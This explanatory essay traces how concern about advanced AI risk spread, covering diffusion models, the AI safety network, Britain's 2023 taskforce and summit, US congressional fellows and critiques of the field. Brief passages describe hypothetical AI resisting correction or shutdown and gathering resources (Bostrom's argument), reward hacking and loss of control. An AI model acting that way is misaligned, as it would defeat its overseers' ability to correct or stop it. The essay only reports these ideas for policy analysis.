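# How concern about advanced AI risk spreads among policymakers and the public

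## What is spreading, and how researchers study the spread of ideas

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe or human extinction. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In misuse, an AI system does what its user asks, and the user intends harm. For example, a group might use AI to help make a pathogen, or a government might use it to attack another country's power grid. Either could lead to extinction or to a lesser disaster, so a person can take loss of control or misuse seriously and still think extinction far-fetched.

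Warnings about advanced AI once came from a few researchers. By late 2026, majorities in opinion polls share the concern and legislators in several countries cite it, but they do not all mean the same thing. A voter may fear what terrorists could do with AI and regard a loss of control as science fiction, while an engineer may worry about losing control of AI and dismiss the threat from terrorists. To explain how the concern spread, researchers first have to define which concern they mean, and then what counts as adopting it.

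### Five meanings of adoption

Diffusion is the spread of an idea, practice or law through a population over time. Researchers use "adoption" for the point at which a person, organisation or government takes it up. A person adopts a refrigerator by buying it, but adopting concern about AI can mean at least five things. A person may have heard of the risk, believe the danger is real, or give it enough weight to consider it alongside issues such as rents or hospitals when voting. Political scientists call this weight salience. A person may also take a public position by signing a letter or making a speech, and a government may pass a rule.

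Concern about AI risk and political action on AI do not always occur together. Someone may tell a pollster that AI could end civilisation and then choose a candidate based on tax policy. A legislator may speak for a safety bill because a trusted colleague asked, and a parliament may restrict AI to protect jobs although few of its members think the technology could kill anyone.

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) gives the standard account of how a person moves from hearing about something new to acting on it. The communication scholar Everett Rogers set out five stages: knowledge, when a person learns that something new exists and roughly how it works; persuasion, when she forms a favourable or unfavourable attitude to it; decision, when she chooses to adopt or reject it; implementation, when she uses it; and confirmation, when she looks for support for her choice and may reverse it.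 Hearing of AI risk corresponds to knowledge, believing in it to persuasion, and taking a public position or making a rule to decision. The scheme leaves out salience, probably because Rogers mostly studied things like seed and contraceptives, which a household either uses or does not. He allowed that the order can change. For example, an employee whose manager orders her to use a new system decides to adopt it before she forms an opinion of it.

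Rogers counted ideas and policies as innovations too, such as Marxism and a town's smoking ban. He warned that researchers have trouble tracing who has adopted an idea. He also thought ideas spread more slowly because other people cannot see them in use. Visibility was one of several perceived qualities he used to explain how fast innovations spread.

Observable behavior may also mislead researchers about what people believe. Rogers retells the story of a health worker who spent two years trying to persuade the women of Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, to boil their drinking water. Eleven families began doing so. One woman in the village boiled water every morning but knew nothing about germs. She did it because local custom reserved boiled water for the sick, and she considered herself sick. An observer who counted pots on stoves would have assumed that the health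 worker had persuaded her. Counting votes for AI safety bills is a weak measure of belief in AI risk for the same reason, since legislators may support a bill without being worried about that risk.

Officials can also go for generations without passing a rule, even when good evidence is available to them. In 1601 an English captain gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not make citrus standard until 1795, and the Board of Trade did not do so for merchant ships until 1865. Rogers attributes the delay partly to competing remedies that each had supporters, and partly to the low standing of James Lind, the naval physician who repeated the test in 1747.

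### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

The classic study in the field examined how farmers had come to plant hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station funded the sociologist Bryce Ryan to do the research in 1942. Ryan had his research assistant, Neal Gross, interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, as Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* recounts.

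Ryan and Gross published their results in 1943. The dates when farmers adopted the seed formed a bell-shaped curve, with a few farmers early, most in the middle and a few late. Most farmers had first heard of hybrid corn from salesmen, but neighbours did the most to persuade them to try it. The farmers were answering from memory, often years later, which makes their answers less reliable. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross stressed how fast and complete the change had been. The seed left the experimental stage about 1927 and was in practically universal use in Iowa little more than ten years later, yet some farmers had planted it a decade before others did.

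Adding up a bell curve of this sort year by year gives an S-shaped curve, in which the total climbs slowly, then steeply, then flattens as few people remain who have not adopted. Rogers found the same shape for most innovations and put the take-off at between 10 and 20 percent adoption, when acquaintances begin to spread the idea by talking to one another. He also generalised the Iowa farmers' account, concluding that mass media are the quickest way to tell people that something exists, but that conversation with people of similar standing is better at persuading them to accept it.

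### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the two influences into one equation. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on sales of eleven household goods and obtained good predictions of when first purchases would peak and how high the peak would be. The starting point, as the teaching note *The Bass Model* sets it out, is the chance that a person who has not yet adopted will do so now. Bass made that chance the sum of a constant, p, and a second constant, q, multiplied by the share of the group that has already adopted. Multiplying the chance by the number of people still outside gives the number who come in:

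new adopters = (p + q × share already adopted) × those who have not adopted

The constant p stands for external influence, which is adoption caused by a source outside the group, such as news coverage, advertising or an event. The constant q stands for internal influence, which is adoption caused by members who have already adopted. The marketing notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* list published averages from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q.

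In this example, adoption means coming to believe that advanced AI risk is real, and a group of 100 people has p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. Nobody believes it at the start, so internal influence is zero and the first period brings 0.03 × 100 = 3 new believers. In the second period, the share of believers is 0.03, so each of the other 97 people has a 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414 chance of adopting the belief, which yields 4.0 new believers. By the third period, 7 percent believe, the chance has risen to 0.0567, and 93 people remain, which yields 5.3 more. The number of new believers per period grows until the eighth, when it reaches 11.0, about 9.5 of them through internal influence. It then falls because too few nonbelievers remain.

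Now suppose that in the third period a shocking news story lifts p from 0.03 to 0.20, and that p falls straight back afterwards.

| Period | New believers, no event | Total | New believers, event in period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 27.3 | 10.8 | 48.7 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 11.0 | 59.8 |
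| 7 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 10.3 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 58.8 | 8.9 | 79.0 |

In the fourth period, 9.8 people join. That is less than half as many as in the third, but still well above the 6.7 who would have joined without the event, because the extra believers are now influencing others. From then on, the group is about two periods ahead of where it would have been. This gain depends on q. If q were zero, the same story would bring in about 19 people in the third period and 2.3 in the fourth, and the new believers would not influence anyone else.

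The model's assumptions fit products such as refrigerators better than beliefs. Bass assumed that everyone in the target group eventually adopts, so the event in the example changes how soon they all adopt but not the final total. With a disputed claim about the future, nobody knows how many people will eventually believe it, and an event might increase that number. The model also covers only first purchases, which can't be undone, whereas people can change their minds (Rogers called this discontinuance), and salience in particular can fade within weeks. A version of the model for salience would need a third term for people dropping out. The simple version works well for separating a burst of outside attention from the slower growth that follows it.

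### Why one contact may not be enough

In Bass's equation, each additional adopter raises everyone else's chance of adopting by the same small amount. The sociologist Mark Granovetter instead proposed, in "Threshold Models of Collective Action" (1978), that each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of zero starts a riot, the person with a threshold of one joins, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only the first person riots. The two crowds differ by one person, so an observer who inferred their attitudes from the outcome would be badly wrong. By the same logic, many members of a legislature could be privately worried about AI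 but say almost nothing about it in public, if each is waiting for a few others to speak first.

The best social network for spreading something depends on how many contacts it takes for a person to pick it up. Information and disease are simple contagions, in which one contact is usually enough. They spread fastest when people have ties to distant strangers, since a friend's friend mostly repeats what one already knows. That repetition becomes useful in what sociologists call a complex contagion, where people need to hear from several others before they act.

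Damon Centola, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the two possibilities directly in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people from health websites, gave each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies", and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another. In the random kind, he rewired the ties to remove this overlap while keeping each person's number of buddies the same. He then had one randomly chosen member send out invitations to register for an online health forum that only participants could see. Whenever a participant registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same.

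Centola ran six such pairs of networks for three weeks each. On average, 53.77 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26 percent in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller but still significant effect. Further invitations had no detectable effect, though few people received that many. Fewer than 15 percent of those who registered after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three.

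Registering for a website takes little effort, and the participants did not know their buddies. Centola expected demanding or unconventional behaviour to need more reinforcement than joining his forum did, but his experiment did not test that. If he is right, awareness of AI risk should spread as a simple contagion, since one headline is enough to make someone aware of it. A politician's decision to take a public position that might be embarrassing should depend more on whether several colleagues in the same circle have already taken it.

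### Contagion or shared exposure

When it starts to rain, many people open their umbrellas at once without copying one another. Granovetter borrowed this example from Max Weber to warn that people who seem to be influencing one another may all be responding to the same external cause. Researchers face this difficulty when they see a concern spread through a network of acquaintances. One instructive case involves an antibiotic.

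*Medical Innovation* (1966), by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, traced how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, which the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked doctors which colleagues they discussed medical practice with or went to for advice, and researchers searched prescription records to find when each began using the drug. Coleman and his co-authors concluded that much of the spread came through these social contacts. The study became a standard demonstration that innovations pass from person to person, and later scholars used its data to test their own theories of how this happens.

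*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalyzed the data and added advertising, which the sociologists had left out. Lederle had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the drug's first year, along with salesmen's visits and journal advertisements. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three widely read medical journals, reduced the weight of old advertisements by a quarter each month, and added the result to a statistical model of each doctor's chance of adopting the drug in a given month. Before they added advertising, contagion was statistically significant on all four of their measures. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who had adopted as for doctors with none. Once they added advertising, none of the four effects remained significant, while Lederle's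 advertising was associated with adoption in every version of the model, though only weakly in one.

This is strong evidence that the original data do not demonstrate contagion, but weaker evidence that there was none. Lederle's accumulated advertising and the share of colleagues already using the drug rose together over the 17 months, so no statistical method can cleanly separate their effects. Van den Bulte and Lilien also conceded that their model merges hearing of a drug with judging it, so heavy advertising at the first step could hide a moderate influence of colleagues at the second. The doctors' recollections fit that possibility. Among 87 who described how they had come to adopt the drug, 52 percent named a salesman as their first source of information and 10 percent named a colleague. For the last source before adopting, 5 percent named a salesman and 28 percent a colleague.

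Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) later found, in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, that adoption of a new drug spread through doctors' networks, even after controlling for marketing effort and other confounding factors. The strength of the effect depended on how much doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and on how much of the drug their contacts prescribed.

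An S-shaped rise in concern does not show that people are persuading one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the example of a product whose price falls steadily while the most that people will pay for it follows a bell curve. The number of buyers then follows an S-curve even if none of them talk to each other. Similarly, if AI systems improve steadily and people differ in the same way in how impressive a system must be to frighten them, the number of frightened people will follow an S-curve without any persuasion.

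Even the founding example, the adoption of hybrid corn, looks different once outside influences are considered. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought* (Sutch, 2011) calculates that hybrid seed cost an Iowa farmer about $2 an acre in the early 1930s. With corn at 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to profit, and field trials suggested a gain of four to six. Sutch argues that early adopters planted it anyway because of promotion. Seed companies offered free trials, and Henry A. Wallace, founder of the largest of those companies, became US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and used the department to advocate hybrids.

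During the drought of 1936, hybrid corn yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, and by the next year its share of the state's corn acreage had jumped by 21 percentage points. The drought was a one-time external shock like the one in the worked example, but it also led to better seed, because seed companies spent the new profits on research. Bass's equation does not include that effect. Sutch compared 44 farming districts and found that those with worse harvests in 1936 reached 40 percent hybrid acreage modestly sooner. He estimated that a harvest that fell fifty percentage points further below normal brought the date forward by about nine months. He could not say how much of the jump came from the drought and how much from the government yearbook that promoted hybrids the same year, and he did not rule out some contagion between neighbouring districts.

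The same puzzle is harder to solve for concern about AI, because beliefs leave no prescription records and almost everyone sees the same headlines. A senator who calls for AI regulation a month after two colleagues may have followed them, or all three may have read the same resignation letter or met the same lobbyist. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs dated records of who was in contact with whom, and a measure of what reached all of them from outside. An experiment in which the researcher decides who hears what, as Centola did, is better still. The same problem arises when governments pass similar AI rules one after another, since they may be learning from, competing with, imitating or pressuring one another, or simply reacting to the same event.

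## The experts, funders and advisers who carried the concern into government

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned in a 1960 essay that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to *Contesting AI Safety* in Tech Policy Press. Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would design better ones in turn, which Good called an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

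People read this argument for decades before any organisation took it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of such machines, but he came to think them dangerous and turned the institute to working out how to control them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

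Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) filled in the steps Good had skipped. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. Whatever the goal, the system will usually do better at it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gathering resources. People who try to correct the system or turn it off are then in its way, and they will probably lose if it is far more capable than they are. Recommendations from Elon Musk and Bill Gates took the argument well beyond philosophy departments.

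In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the year before, invited Bostrom's circle and leading AI researchers to a private conference in Puerto Rico. The conference produced an open letter that asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. In 2014, a computer scientist who publicly worried about superintelligence risked looking foolish, the sort of situation Granovetter's thresholds describe. The conference showed such people that respected colleagues shared the worry. This is a plausible interpretation, but nobody measured the effect at the time.

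The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned the philosophers' worry into five problems that engineers could work on, as Roytburg and Miller (2026) describe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The field was still small in 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* described it as a nascent research community, with workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own.

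### Money and recruitment

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a think tank that advises Washington on AI and national security. In Britain, researchers at Bostrom's institute built up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy and lent a staff member to the Cabinet Office.

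Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members, looking at its web forums, careers advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, debates it online, and takes a job at an AI company. At each stage she hears about AI risk from people who also know one another, which is the kind of clustered network that spread behaviour further in Centola's experiment.

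The same authors argue that money helped push these ideas into the mainstream in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his exchange that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The surge of public interest in 2023 therefore followed both the grants and a product that startled millions of people. The grants are a poor explanation for why officials became interested, though they may well account for who was ready with an explanation when officials wanted one.

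### Whether the group is an epistemic community

Political scientists call expert networks that shape policy epistemic communities. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue on the subject, defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

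Haas thought that such a community gains influence when officials face a problem they do not understand. Officials often fail to notice their ignorance until a crisis or shock forces them to ask for help. The experts then explain the causes, rule out some options and help define the state's interests. If members go on to take posts in ministries or international bodies, their view can become part of how those bodies work. Unlike interest groups, he wrote, these communities would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

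People worried about advanced AI fit parts of this definition well. They share values, largely those of effective altruism and longtermism, and they agree that very capable systems could escape human control. They are less united on policy, since some work at the companies building the most advanced systems and others want that work to stop. Their standards of evidence fit Haas's definition least. Much of their argument concerned systems that did not yet exist, so they relied on forecasts, thought experiments and small demonstrations, which many other AI researchers did not accept as proof. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, computing's highest prize, dismisses the idea. It is also unclear what finding would make members withdraw, because a system that behaves well today does not refute a prediction about a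 stronger one.

Ahmed and colleagues call the group an epistemic community, but their definition is looser than Haas's and requires only clearly shared values and methods of producing knowledge. A group can meet that standard without outsiders recognising its expertise. Judged by Haas's definition, the network of the early 2020s had the shared beliefs and common project but only a partial claim to authority. It gained much of that claim in 2023, when Bengio and Hinton joined in the warnings.

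A list of conditions for influence gives another way to test the fit. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) takes five of them from the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross and applies them to AI researchers in general:

- the issue is uncertain and salient;
- the experts can reach decision-makers and understand them;
- the field has respected data and suits the norms of existing institutions;
- the experts act early, or in a technical phase of policymaking;
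- they are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.

In Britain in 2023 the network met the first, second and fourth conditions. It had little of the respected data in the third, and on the fifth it was more united than the AI profession as a whole. The whole approach also calls for caution. Cross (2013) writes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it looked at single cases of scientists. A single case in which experts advised and governments acted cannot show that the advice caused the action. Dated records can help establish whether it did, and the British government left many.

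### Sunak's turn in 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the UK planned to regulate AI lightly. Its March 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply a set of general principles. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described ministers as cautious about giving the rules legal force or creating a new regulator. The white paper mentioned existential risk as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a new central unit would monitor. CSER welcomed the passage and offered to advise the government on how to put it into practice. Boris Johnson's government had already written in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously.

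On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, presented the taskforce mainly as a way to increase growth, promising "sovereign" British capability, pilots in public services and faster productivity gains. It treated safety as important chiefly because the public and businesses would not adopt systems they did not trust. Matt Clifford was to advise the prime minister on setting up the taskforce until the government found a chair. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and chaired a state agency that funds ambitious research. Time describes him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and credits him with helping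 to design the taskforce.

A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Six days later, all three executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

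On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials cited the experts' warning from the week before. They also gave reasons unrelated to extinction: Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, leaving the European Union allowed it to act faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic supplied supporting quotations.

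The taskforce's purpose changed next, though it kept the £100 million that ministers had announced in April. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He had written in the *Financial Times* that April against a race to build "God-like AI". *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus and reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. By 7 September, when the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth was describing its mission as evaluating risk from the most advanced systems.

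Hogarth's first progress report shows how much the government depended on outsiders. He wrote that when he arrived in June, his department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. In eleven weeks he assembled a team with more than fifty years of such experience combined, drawn from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits. His advisory board included Bengio; Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models; and the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement just over three months earlier.

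Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that the claims about extinction seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The dates support only part of this, because the taskforce and the Downing Street meeting came before the statement. It cannot have caused them, although earlier warnings that spring might have. It could have influenced the summit and the taskforce's new purpose, and officials cited it when they announced the summit. But Sunak had other reasons to host a summit, and he was already in touch with the people who signed.

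Haas's account fits this sequence quite well. Officials faced a technology that almost none of them understood, a shock made their lack of understanding obvious, and they brought experts into government. Haas also allowed for leaders who consult experts for their own political ends, and thought the experts might still move them further than they had planned. But two investors, Clifford and Hogarth, did most of the connecting between experts and officials. An account that considers only scientists would miss such intermediaries, who carry expert claims to people who do not follow the experts directly.

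Sunak's own position changed more slowly than his institutions did. In June, The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he answered a question about existential risk by talking about jobs and misuse by bad actors. By late October, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, he was saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while still defending a light approach to regulation. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reports that he favoured this approach because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The Institute for Government contrasted his activity abroad with his restraint at home.

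Sunak had publicly adopted the concern and funded a body to study it, but he had not adopted a rule. On 2 November, as the summit at Bletchley Park closed, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its survival under a new government is some evidence for Haas's claim that experts' influence lasts once they hold posts.

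### Funded staff in Washington

In the United States, the concern reached government through staff in individual offices. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the main findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three senators had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 act allows non-profits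 to pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

These placements prove that the fellows had access, but their influence is harder to establish, because a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it. To test for influence, a researcher would need to compare what similar offices did with and without a fellow, or what one office did before and after its fellow arrived. Lazzaro treats the fellows as directly influencing policy, but her account includes no such comparison.

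Fellows in Congress also had far less power than Hogarth, who had a budget and reported to a prime minister who could set up a new body by announcing it. A fellow serves one legislator out of 535, and any bill needs majorities in both chambers. The closer American parallel is in the executive branch, where President Biden signed an order in October 2023 requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile account, reports that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, heavily shaped that order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been the first director of CSET. The same article objects to a plan to bring Christiano, by then an adviser in London, into the new US AI Safety Institute.

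Some of the work these people did in office was not about catastrophe. Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the Biden White House, where his main achievements included helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Because that policy was meant to slow a rival, counting former CSET staff in government would overstate how far concern about extinction had spread.

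### The International AI Safety Report

Advisers leave when governments change, and officials can easily consult only experts who agree with them. Countries at the Bletchley summit therefore backed a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government asked Bengio to chair it, supported by a team of academics and an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, a limit that *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as part of a wider effort to build scientific consensus.

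An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second edition followed in February 2026 with more than a hundred experts. Both editions cover deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control), and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. The 2025 edition says that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is strong, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary, and if they wait, it may be too late to prevent harm.

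The choice of contributors addresses some of the doubts about recognised expertise. The senior advisers to the interim version included Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both warn of catastrophe. They also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist known for her work on civil rights and AI. An official who reads the report learns where the experts disagree, which she would not learn from a fellow whose funder holds one of the views. It is hard to tell whether officials act on the report, since it recommends nothing that a government could visibly follow.

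The arrangement also depends heavily on one country. Britain's AI Safety Institute ran the first effort, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* leaves open who will run it in future. Some people had suggested handing it to the international network of safety institutes, perhaps together with a more representative body such as the UN.

### The charge that a narrow network captured the debate

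The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that in 2023 fears about extinction drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, and from passing new rules and enforcing existing laws. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so devoting them to speculative disasters leaves less for people harmed today by biased or carelessly built systems.

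Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two camps are by mapping who had written with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps. The split was smaller when they shuffled the labels at random. Their data leave out preprints, where much AI safety work appears, and co-authorship does not show which camp ministers listened to. Still, the result makes it plausible that officials who consulted one group would hear little from the other.

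The British record gives weaker support to the idea that concern about extinction pushed out concern about present harms. Sunak's government had decided against new laws in March 2023, before extinction dominated the headlines, so his turn towards safety did not displace a plan to legislate on present harms. The taskforce also widened its recruitment. Its partners in September included the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help evaluate social effects. By the end of October it had hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and had earlier helped to run GovAI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Survey experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings reduce the public's concern about present harms, though they cannot show how ministers divided their time.

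Critics also say that the network served the companies. In 2023 they could point to the chief executives in Downing Street, the fellow from OpenAI in Blumenthal's office and Karnofsky's former seat on OpenAI's board. The safety tests that Sunak promised relied on access that companies granted voluntarily, and leaders who warned of distant catastrophe faced no new duties at home. Sunak later went to work for two of the companies involved. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets jobs for former British ministers, lists him as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports his statement that his Microsoft salary would go to his charity. He took these jobs fifteen months after leaving office, so they are weak evidence of his motives in 2023, but they show how close the government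 and the companies had become.

Officials took some precautions against such conflicts. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. That is the funder's description of itself, and how companies acted once legislators began to propose binding rules is better evidence. AI Now notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. By 2025 the industry had committed large sums to campaigns against AI laws. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million political action committees, including Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and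 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That same year David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Open Philanthropy's money for spreading fear of AI.

Much of the industry has spent money fighting the network, which would be odd if the network were simply a front for industry. The timing suggests a narrower version of the charge, that general warnings cost companies little in 2023 and may even have helped them by making their products sound powerful, whereas specific bills threatened to cost them a lot. Critics can fairly cite Anthropic, whose founders came from the same circles as many of the advisers, as an exception.

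Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the network failed by its own standards, because people who fear advanced AI have so far only sped up its development. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety as a reason for starting their companies, which went on to build some of the most capable systems in the world. Neither side can settle whether other companies would have built such systems nearly as fast without OpenAI and Anthropic.

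The charge of narrowness is the best supported, and parts of the field now accept it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that a relatively small group has gained outsized sway over policy, and proposes making the group's claims easier for outsiders to check. Researchers would have to document their work openly, publish what they produce and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems.

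## How briefings change lawmakers, and how lawmakers change each other

The advisers and fellows of 2023 reached a few ministers and senators, but most legislators had nobody comparable to ask. A British member of Parliament (MP) usually employs three to five people, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. In late 2024 the campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began meeting such legislators to warn them about it. Its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

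### ControlAI's briefings

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes meeting more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for people with an interest in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction and kept writing until they answered. A briefing took 45 minutes, and at the end she tried to ask which colleague might want one too.

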